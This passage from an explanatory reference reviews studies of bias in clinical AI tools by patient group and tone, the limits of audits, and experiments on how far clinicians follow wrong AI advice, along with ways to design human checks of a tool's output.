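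A patient's writing style can affect a tool's accuracy more than the patient's gender does. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians at judging whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

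Rewriting a case may accidentally change its medical content, and then the advice should change too. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after rewriting. Accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B across changes in gender and tone, but only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. But the results suggest that a patient who writes in a panic could get worse advice than one who describes the same symptoms calmly.

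#### A test that found no effect

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) reports on 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The models assessed written pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Some versions stated these outright, and others implied them through a name, in case an explicit mention made a model more careful. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale.

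This is encouraging, because doctors give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain treatment than White patients, and models could have picked up the same pattern from medical text. Two much older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, did treat groups differently in an earlier test that used some of the same cases. The new evidence is weaker for opioids, because the researchers' first, smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended them.

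The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race or sex. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital could therefore avoid racial bias and still give all its patients poor advice about pain.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite a study in which a clinical model, given the same prompt twice, chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of that model's answers, nearly all the changes could be due to chance. Some earlier reports of bias lacked this baseline and may have counted ordinary inconsistency as bias.

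The results conflict partly because the studies changed different details and used different models and tasks. A test on pain cases is weak evidence about the effects of income or writing style. These tests also give a model the same facts about every patient, whereas doctors may write shorter or less sympathetic notes about some groups. A model could pass every such test and still give those patients worse advice, because it would be working from worse notes.

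### Why an audit can miss the problem

An audit usually compares a tool's output with a label, and the label may carry the same bias as the tool. The care-management algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its predicted costs with actual costs, because Black patients' care did cost less.

The same problem could arise in diagnosing sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if an oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that in two large groups, about 20% fewer of Black participants' breathing disturbances met this standard. A measure based on heart rate showed no comparable difference, which suggests the oxygen measurement caused the difference. If a company trained a home sleep test on the clinics'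 counts, the test would undercount breathing disturbances in Black patients but appear accurate when audited against the same counts.

An audit can also miss a problem because nobody recorded which patients were in the group. Hospital records may list ethnicity but rarely skin tone, income or how fluently a patient speaks. Even ethnicity is often missing. In the English oximeter study, it was missing or not stated for 111 of the 848 patients with linked records.

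Finally, an audit may use a measure that does not reflect the harm. The international standard for oximeters judged them by a single measure of overall error. In the study by Martin and colleagues, this measure showed no consistent difference by skin tone, even though missed cases differed greatly. Hospitals also have no standard method to adopt. In 2024 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed way of routinely measuring bias in models already in use.

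### How over-trust makes the harm worse

People check for errors where they expect them. A nurse may expect the tool in the first table to find 90% of cases, which is about right for most patients but far too high for one in ten. If she skips her own check whenever the tool finds nothing, she also skips it for those patients, who need it most.

She may not discover her mistake by using the tool. Even if she noticed every miss, 60 of the 100 would be among everyone else and only 40 in the group. The tool would seem to fail everyone else more often, unless she also kept track of how many ill patients were in each group.

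Trust also affects how clinicians interpret a surprising result. A doctor who doubted the care-management algorithm might ask why such a sick patient had such a low score, while one who trusted it might conclude that the patient was less sick than he seemed, not knowing that the score reflected years of too little care. In one experiment, clinicians followed a model that researchers had deliberately biased.

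### How to check a tool for each group

#### Choose the groups in advance

A hospital can use the causes above to choose which groups to check. It should compare patients by skin tone if the tool uses a light sensor, and by accent and speech disorder if the tool transcribes speech. If the tool's training label depends on past care, the hospital should check patients who had trouble getting care. It may also need to divide a group by severity, as the aphasia results showed.

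The hospital should list the groups it will compare before it sees any results. If it compares 20 groups that do not differ, using the usual 5% standard for each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference. Young and Matthews made so many comparisons that about 69 would have looked significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons.

#### Collect enough patients

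For sensitivity, the relevant sample size is the number of ill patients in the group. The table is based on three assumptions: the tool finds 60% of the ill patients in the test, 5% of all patients are ill, and the group makes up a tenth of all patients.

| Ill patients from the group | Found | 95% interval for the true sensitivity | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% | 1,000 |
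| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% | 4,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% | 20,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 80,000 |

With 20 ill patients from this group, the hospital can conclude that the tool detects a smaller share of their cases than the 93% it detects for everyone else, but it cannot tell whether the tool misses a fifth of the group's cases or nearly two-thirds. With 5, the hospital cannot even rule out that the tool works equally well for both groups. A seller who says a test "found no difference" should therefore also say how many ill patients from each group the test included.

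The hospital can find 100 ill patients from the group by searching past records or pooling cases with other hospitals, so it does not have to test 20,000 people. Martin and colleagues deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would have included.

#### Compare missed cases and false alarms separately

A single accuracy figure may not show two errors that move in opposite directions, as they did for the oximeters. To see both, the hospital needs each group's sensitivity and specificity, converted into numbers of patients.

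If the tool is a language model, the hospital can change one detail of a prompt at a time and check whether the advice changes more often than it does when staff repeat the same prompt. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, since one unusual name could change the advice by itself. They also recommend testing each version and setting that staff will use.

#### Inspect the label

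One item on the bias checklist is whether a model predicts an appropriate proxy for what patients need. To check this, staff can ask who or what produced the label, and whether a sick person in each group would have been equally likely to receive it. They can then compare a sample of the labels with a more direct measure, such as blood samples for an oximeter or signs of uncontrolled illness for a cost model. This takes time and money, but testing more patients against a biased label would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

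#### Decide what to do about a gap

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the tool | The cause is known, and the hospital can test the new version | Predict illness in place of cost |
| Restrict its use | Staff can tell whom to exclude, and those patients have a good alternative | Write notes by hand when a patient has severe aphasia |
| Disclose the gap | The gap is small or no better tool exists, and staff can act on a warning | Tell nurses that a falling oxygen reading matters even if it is still in range |
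| Refuse the tool | The gap is large or unknown, and nobody else would catch the misses | Reject a skin cancer app that has never faced a test on dark skin and that sends results straight to patients |

Fixing the tool is best when possible, because the other options either leave the gap or take something away from patients. Restricting the tool can also be unfair. Many people with aphasia, for example, find it hard to write or type, so they may depend on speech recognition more than others do. Five of the seven whom Mei and colleagues surveyed said it worked "moderately well" for them.

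Disclosure is the weakest of the four because staff must remember the gap and compensate for it with each patient. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to consider a patient's other signs and to give trends more weight than single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. They could not offer a simple correction because the size of the error depends on the device and the oxygen level.

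### Should different groups have different thresholds?

Another possible remedy is to set a tool's alarm at a different level for each group. If an oximeter reads about 1 point too high for people with dark skin, nurses could respond to those patients at 95% instead of 94%. Supporters can argue that a single threshold already treats people unequally, because the same reading corresponds to a lower true oxygen level in some patients. Doctors also accept different thresholds elsewhere, such as diagnosing anemia at a lower hemoglobin level in women than in men.

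Ali Azarbarzin, first author on the sleep apnea study, rejects different diagnostic thresholds based on race and wants measurements that are accurate for everyone. For years, doctors judged Black patients' lung function tests against lower expected values, so some patients with damaged lungs appeared normal. In 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should stop considering race when they interpret these tests. Adjusting an oximeter by race would also misclassify many people, because skin tone varies widely within every racial group.

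Moving an oximeter's threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, as with the Epic sepsis model. Martin and colleagues found that oximeters tended to be worse at distinguishing low oxygen levels from normal ones in patients with darker skin. Even a well-chosen threshold would therefore leave those patients with more missed cases, more false alarms or both, compared with patients with lighter skin.

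Equalizing one kind of error can also leave another unequal. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, but 20% of one group have the disease and only 5% of the other. About 69% of alarms will be correct in the first group and 32% in the second. Changing the thresholds to bring those two figures closer would make the sensitivity or specificity unequal. The hospital has to decide which error matters most. When a missed case can kill and a false alarm leads only to a blood test, it makes sense to equalize sensitivity and accept more false alarms.

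The oximeter adjustment would correct a measured error in a device, whereas the lung function adjustment assumed that lower lung function was normal for Black people. Correcting a measured error is easier to defend, as long as the hospital knows the error for its own model of oximeter and measures skin tone instead of guessing it from race. Sorting patients by race could also conflict with anti-discrimination law. Until better sensors arrive, a simpler option is to respond to every patient at 95%. This would find more patients with dark skin whose oxygen is low, but nurses would have to answer more false alarms, mostly from patients with lighter skin.

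## Predicting how clinicians will rely on the tool

Even if a hospital knows how often a tool is right for each group of patients, it may not know how often its staff will be right when they use it. Their accuracy also depends on how much of the tool's advice they accept and whether they accept less of it when it is wrong.

### The break-even point

Suppose doctors working alone reach the right diagnosis in 75% of cases. With a tool's advice in front of them, they are right in 90% of the cases where the advice is right and in 45% of the cases where it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the tool is right, then:

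accuracy with the tool = p × 90% + (1 − p) × 45%

The tool starts to help when this figure passes 75%:

break-even share = (unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice) = (75 − 45) ÷ (90 − 45) = 2/3

Right advice adds 15 points and wrong advice subtracts 30, so it takes two right answers to make up for each wrong one. The tool must therefore be right in more than two-thirds of cases to help on balance.

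| Share of cases in which the tool is right | Doctors' accuracy with the tool | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | −7.5 points |
| 67% | 75% | None |
| 80% | 81% | +6 points |
| 95% | 88% | +13 points |

If the doctors came to trust the tool more and were right in only 20% of the cases where it was wrong, the break-even share would rise to 79%. A tool can also pass this test on average but fail it for some patients. The tool in the earlier example finds 60% of the ill patients in one group and 93% of those outside it. Clinicians who relied on it as these doctors do would find 72% of the ill patients in the group, fewer than they would find without the tool, and 87% of those outside it.

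Predicting the effect of reliance requires knowing how accurate clinicians are without the tool, when its advice is right, and when its advice is wrong. Few experiments have measured all three.

### What wrong advice does in experiments

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

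| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But all readers saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study didn't measure their accuracy without one. The drop in accuracy when suggestions were wrong therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones.

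Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, also in 2023. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. These were the results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*:

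| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | n/a |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations were meant to help clinicians spot a faulty model, but the 2-point difference they made to clinicians' accuracy with the biased model was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased against particular types of patient. Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered their accuracy by about 11 points and a standard one raised it by about 3, so it would take roughly four standard predictions to offset each biased one.

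Doctors trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

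If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, those physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases. This loss is measured against good advice rather than no advice, so part of it is the benefit of good advice that they did not get. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the problem even though it did not prevent it.

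A tool can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If software flags nine cancers in ten, prompts need to raise readers' sensitivity on those nine by only about 4 percentage points to make up for this loss. A screening programme could easily detect more cancers overall, but the women whose cancers the software missed would be worse off than if readers had worked without it.

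### Studies in which the tool made its own errors

Researchers who plant errors choose how many there are and how convincing they look. Other researchers have used a working tool and waited for it to make errors.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates beside the images. Their estimates improved overall, but they abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

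Researchers can also measure how far a person moves toward advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In this study, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. This can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than using either one alone. It becomes a mistake when the expert gives bad advice the same weight as good advice.

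Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians judged four real cases, two of them with the software. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong. The published percentages imply that the trainees' score of zero comes from four decisions and the 67% from six. The results fit the pattern in larger studies, but they rest on far too few decisions to establish it.

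*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has the most informative design of the three. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor suggestions, while in the rest it ran without displaying anything. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when the assistant displayed suggestions and in 62.3% when it did not.

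When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Misleading symptoms often cause doctors and software to make the same mistakes, so without the hidden condition the researchers would have blamed the tool for errors that doctors would have made anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to over-reliance or to chance. At least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without the assistant also had no reference books or websites, which probably made it look more useful than it would in a clinic.

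### Holding to a wrong classification against the evidence

In all these studies, doctors judged each case without learning what happened to the patient. Doctors in practice see which patients recover, so they might eventually notice that a tool is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

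In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of patients recovering if they received it and 20% if they did not. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of those in the second group. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, withholding it from about ten more patients in the second group led to about five fewer recoveries. Physicians also rated the drug as more effective in the first group, giving it a score of 70 there and 51 in the second.

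In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was 0, but physicians gave it 68 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47 for the other. The experience of an average participant helps to explain why:

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 23 | 11 |
| Recovered after receiving it | 16 | 8 |
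| Did not receive it | 7 | 19 |
| Recovered without it | 5 | 13 |

The physician would have seen twice as many recoveries after treatment in the first group because they had treated twice as many people there. To notice that the drug was useless, they had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, and the first group had only seven untreated patients. The label had shaped the physicians' choices, which then produced experience that seemed to confirm it.

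Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications. These reasons are a fair defense of how the physicians prescribed at the start, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which should have reflected the outcomes they had seen.

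### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue, in response to such experiments, that wrong information has the same effect whatever its source. If a senior colleague had told the radiologists the wrong grade, or a textbook had listed the wrong treatment, the doctors' accuracy might have fallen just as far. On this view, the experiments measure how doctors respond to bad advice in general, rather than a specific effect of automation.

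In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

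Labeling advice as AI-generated may still matter in other conditions. A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, included only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. One possible reason is that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, and the physicians in this experiment saw no errors.

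Settling the question would take three groups of doctors working on the same cases:

| Group | What the doctors see |
|---|---|
| 1 | No advice |
| 2 | Advice said to come from an AI, sometimes wrong |
| 3 | The same advice in the same words, said to come from a colleague |

On the cases with wrong advice, the difference between groups 1 and 2 would measure the harm the advice does, and the difference between groups 2 and 3 would measure how much of that harm is due to the advice coming from a machine. Researchers would also need to tell groups 2 and 3 the same thing about how often their adviser is right, because it is sensible to follow a more reliable adviser. Gaube's experiment lacked group 1, and the Spanish study lacked group 3.

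A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool mainly needs to know how clinicians perform with it compared with no advice. According to *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, Rodman and Zwaan recommend much the same standard, which is whether a person and an AI together do better than human reasoning alone. Even if a colleague's wrong advice is as persuasive as a tool's, doctors usually ask colleagues about selected cases and after looking for themselves, as Gaube and colleagues note. A tool, by contrast, can give advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion, and it can give every doctor in the hospital the same wrong advice.

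The comparison with a colleague matters more for choosing a remedy. If it makes no difference whether advice comes from an AI tool or a colleague, teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses will probably help less than making them examine the evidence themselves.

### What raises reliance

#### Inexperience

Inexperience is the predictor of over-reliance with the most consistent support. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. These false marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

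In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, those with more training had 0.09 times the odds of following wrong AI advice. If the junior residents followed it half the time, the senior ones would follow it about 8% of the time. An effect this large from 20 people will probably shrink in a bigger study.

Experience protects clinicians less against wrong advice when the case is hard. More than a quarter of the radiologists in Gaube's experiment gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and about as many were right both times. No characteristic the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled. So although a hospital can expect its junior staff to rely more on a tool, it cannot assume that any particular senior doctor will catch the tool's errors.

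#### Time pressure

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of their images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgments more often under the limit, but the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight and their errors were larger. Outside medicine, some experiments found that people relied more on automation when short of time, and another found that they relied on it less. One explanation is that checking a tool takes time, but so does reading its output, so a hurried person may skip whichever takes longer. If the output is a single number beside the image, they will probably skip the check.

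#### Low confidence

People tend to follow a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In the pathology study, experts who were more confident in their own unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Whether confidence predicts more or less reliance can therefore depend on when it is measured. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment, so they became more certain without learning anything new about the image.

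#### Earlier correct advice

Dratsch's team began with ten correct suggestions because they expected a good record to build trust. They had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so the study cannot show how much those ten cases contributed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites evidence that early mistakes make people skeptical of later advice.

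They also divide a tool's overall effect into two parts that add together. The immediate effect is the change in results when someone first uses the tool, and the habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before. Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 6 points on first use, but after six months its users check less and their accuracy falls by 8 points. The overall effect is a loss of 2 points, although a one-day experiment would have found a benefit. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 allowed for changes of this kind.

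#### Attitudes to AI

Like the trust ratings discussed earlier, clinicians' attitudes to AI poorly predict what they will do. In the first of Vinas and colleagues' two experiments, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this tool's reliability predicted how far they followed its labels. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated AI advice as worse but still followed it. A manager who wants to know which staff will over-rely on a tool should watch them use it on cases with known answers.

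### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Experiments that plant errors in a tool's advice can detect when clinicians follow wrong advice, but not when they ignore correct advice. If a tool is right most of the time, ignoring it can do more harm than following it.

The best-known example is the GPT-4 trial described at the start of this reference, in which doctors with access to the model did little better than those without it, and much worse than the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians and estimated the benefit of access at 2 points. The margin of error ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may not have known how to question the model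 well, but the trial tested neither explanation. In the autism study, clinicians who had finished their training were right in only 9 of the 16 cases where the software was right, so they may also have given good advice too little weight.

Research outside medicine has found that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward someone else's estimate, when moving halfway would usually serve them better. Rosbach and colleagues report that general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way toward its estimate, so doctors do not always undervalue a machine's advice.

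The break-even formula can show how much harm under-trust does. Suppose the doctors in the first example largely ignored the tool, and diagnosed 77% of cases correctly when its advice was right and 70% when its advice was wrong. Wrong advice would then do little damage. But if the tool was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be about 77% instead of 88%, and 11 more patients in every 100 would get the wrong diagnosis. If they stopped opening the tool, their accuracy would return to 75%.

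Clinicians often have a reason to stop relying on a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes tools whose frequent false alarms or awkward design made reviewing cases more work. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and students with an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, as it should have. The same loss of trust would be a problem if a few early errors turned staff against a tool that was right 95% of the time.

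Some doctors go further and argue, in a *JAMA* essay reported by Medical Economics, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a supervising doctor may make care worse. In the table above, a tool that was right 95% of the time would be right 7 percentage points more often than the doctors using it. But the argument depends on evidence that the tool is better on real patients, and the essay's examples include simulated exams and written cases. It also assumes that the doctor contributes only a second opinion on the diagnosis, when the doctor may also have gathered the facts that the tool used.

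### What planted errors can and cannot predict

Planted errors are useful because real ones are rare. But in the experiments described here, a quarter to a half of the cases carried wrong advice, far more than a hospital would accept from a working tool. Frequent errors give participants more chances to notice that something is wrong, so the experiments could underestimate how much staff will over-trust a tool that seldom fails. They could also overestimate it, because a careless answer in an experiment harms nobody, and a doctor reading a written case cannot examine the patient again or ask another question.

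Experiments with planted errors also fail to account for how hard each case is. The simple formula assumes that doctors working alone would be right 75% of the time whether or not the tool was right. In the Spanish study, however, doctors and software often made the same mistakes, which suggests that doctors do worse on the cases the tool gets wrong. Suppose a tool is right in five cases out of six, and doctors alone would be right in 80% of those cases but only 50% of the cases it gets wrong. Their unaided average is still 75%. With the tool they are right 90% and 45% of the time, as before. Right advice now raises their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by only 5, so the tool would need to be right in just a third of cases to break even. If the tool fails on cases that doctors find easy, the break-even share will be higher than two-thirds. Planting errors in cases that most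 doctors would have got right also raises the break-even share, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much harm a tool's ordinary errors do.

The experiments therefore predict who will rely on a tool, and in what conditions, better than they predict how many patients will be harmed. A hospital that wants its own estimates can test its staff using errors the tool has made on the hospital's past records. Each person would judge some cases with the tool's output and different cases without it.

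About 100 judgments on cases with wrong advice would measure clinicians' accuracy on such cases to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if staff differ widely. Twelve clinicians could provide them by judging eight such cases each. If the tool is wrong in one case in ten, each clinician would have to read 80 ordinary cases to see eight errors, so in practice the hospital would include more errors than usual in the test. It could then put the three accuracy figures into the formula, using the tool's real error rate instead of the test's. Staff who see so many errors in one session may become warier than they would be on the ward, so the result may overestimate how well they will catch the tool's mistakes.

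## Designing a human check that catches the tool's errors

Clinicians often follow a tool's wrong advice, so a hospital should design and test the human check as carefully as the tool. Hospitals often respond to worries about a tool's mistakes by promising that a clinician will review its output, and regulators may rely on the same promise. In Great Britain, an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes from a recorded consultation, does not count as a medical device if it only summarizes the consultation for a clinician to review (Fox, Markham and colleagues, *One note in three*, 2026).

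### What a check needs

To stop an error, a person needs time to look at the output, information from outside the tool to check it against, the skill to recognize a mistake, and the freedom to disagree and correct it.

The physicians who reviewed renewals in Utah had time and skill, but they saw only what the system had gathered. Someone checking a draft note needs to compare it with their own memory of the visit, a recording or the patient's chart. They also need to know how the tool tends to fail, as well as knowing medicine. How free they are to disagree depends partly on the software. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, reviewers will let through some errors they noticed.

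These conditions multiply:

share of errors caught = share of outputs read × share of errors the reader's information could reveal × share of those they recognize × share of those they correct

If each of the four shares is 80%, the check will catch only 41% of errors. If one of them is close to zero, improving the others will hardly help.

### Working out the time

Suppose software drafts 60 documents a day for a clinician, and each takes 90 seconds to check properly. Checking them all would take 90 minutes. A clinician who has 20 minutes can check 13, so even if they spot every error in those, they would catch only about 22% of the day's errors. They could instead spend 20 seconds on each of the 60, but then they would not check any of them properly. Checking 13 at random gives a good estimate of how often the drafts are wrong, but it doesn't protect the patients whose documents are among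 the other 47.

Ninety seconds may be too little to check a draft note. The review *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each one. At that rate, 60 notes would take four and a half hours. Replies to patients' messages are shorter, but drafting them with AI saves little time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, or 20 minutes over 60 messages. If clinicians checked each draft for 20 seconds longer than in that study, the saving would disappear. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations, warns that errors in drafts can take up doctors' time.

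The easiest remedy may be to produce fewer drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software at one New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply. If 80% of the 60 drafts were also unnecessary, the clinician could check the remaining 12 in 18 minutes.

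### Explanations

Designers often add explanations so that users can judge whether an answer is sound. In the 2023 experiment on respiratory failure described earlier, explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model. One likely reason is that an explanation is not independent of the answer. A language model that misreads a blood result can produce a fluent argument based on the misreading.

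Explanations are more useful when they point to something the reader can check quickly, such as the line in the record that a dose came from. They still take time to read, and they cannot reveal a fact the tool never received.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

Doctors can also record a diagnosis before seeing the tool's, as the second reader does in the screening example. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing the AI's answer first. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and comment on any differences.

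| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctor decides first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher. They were also 92 seconds faster per case, once the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

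This is good evidence that working with the model helped on these cases, but weak evidence against deciding first. The model did much better than unaided doctors, and the researchers planted no errors, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. A check has to work when the tool is wrong, and the trial did not report those cases separately.

Deciding first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. Everett's team used this record to show that doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they consulted the AI. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first cannot count how often the tool leads a doctor to abandon a correct decision.

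The trial also showed that the model's second opinion was not independent, because doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked without the doctor's answers. Instructing the model to disregard the doctor's views did not fully prevent this. A safer design would run the model on the case alone and hide its answer until the doctor has decided. Even that would not catch errors that the doctor and the model both make.

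The gains were much larger than the 2-point gain in the earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new design, but the doctors' greater experience with generative AI may explain part of the difference. In the earlier trial, 32% of doctors were using it for the first time, compared with 8% in this one.

### Confidence cues

If software could flag its doubtful answers, doctors could spend their limited checking time on those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

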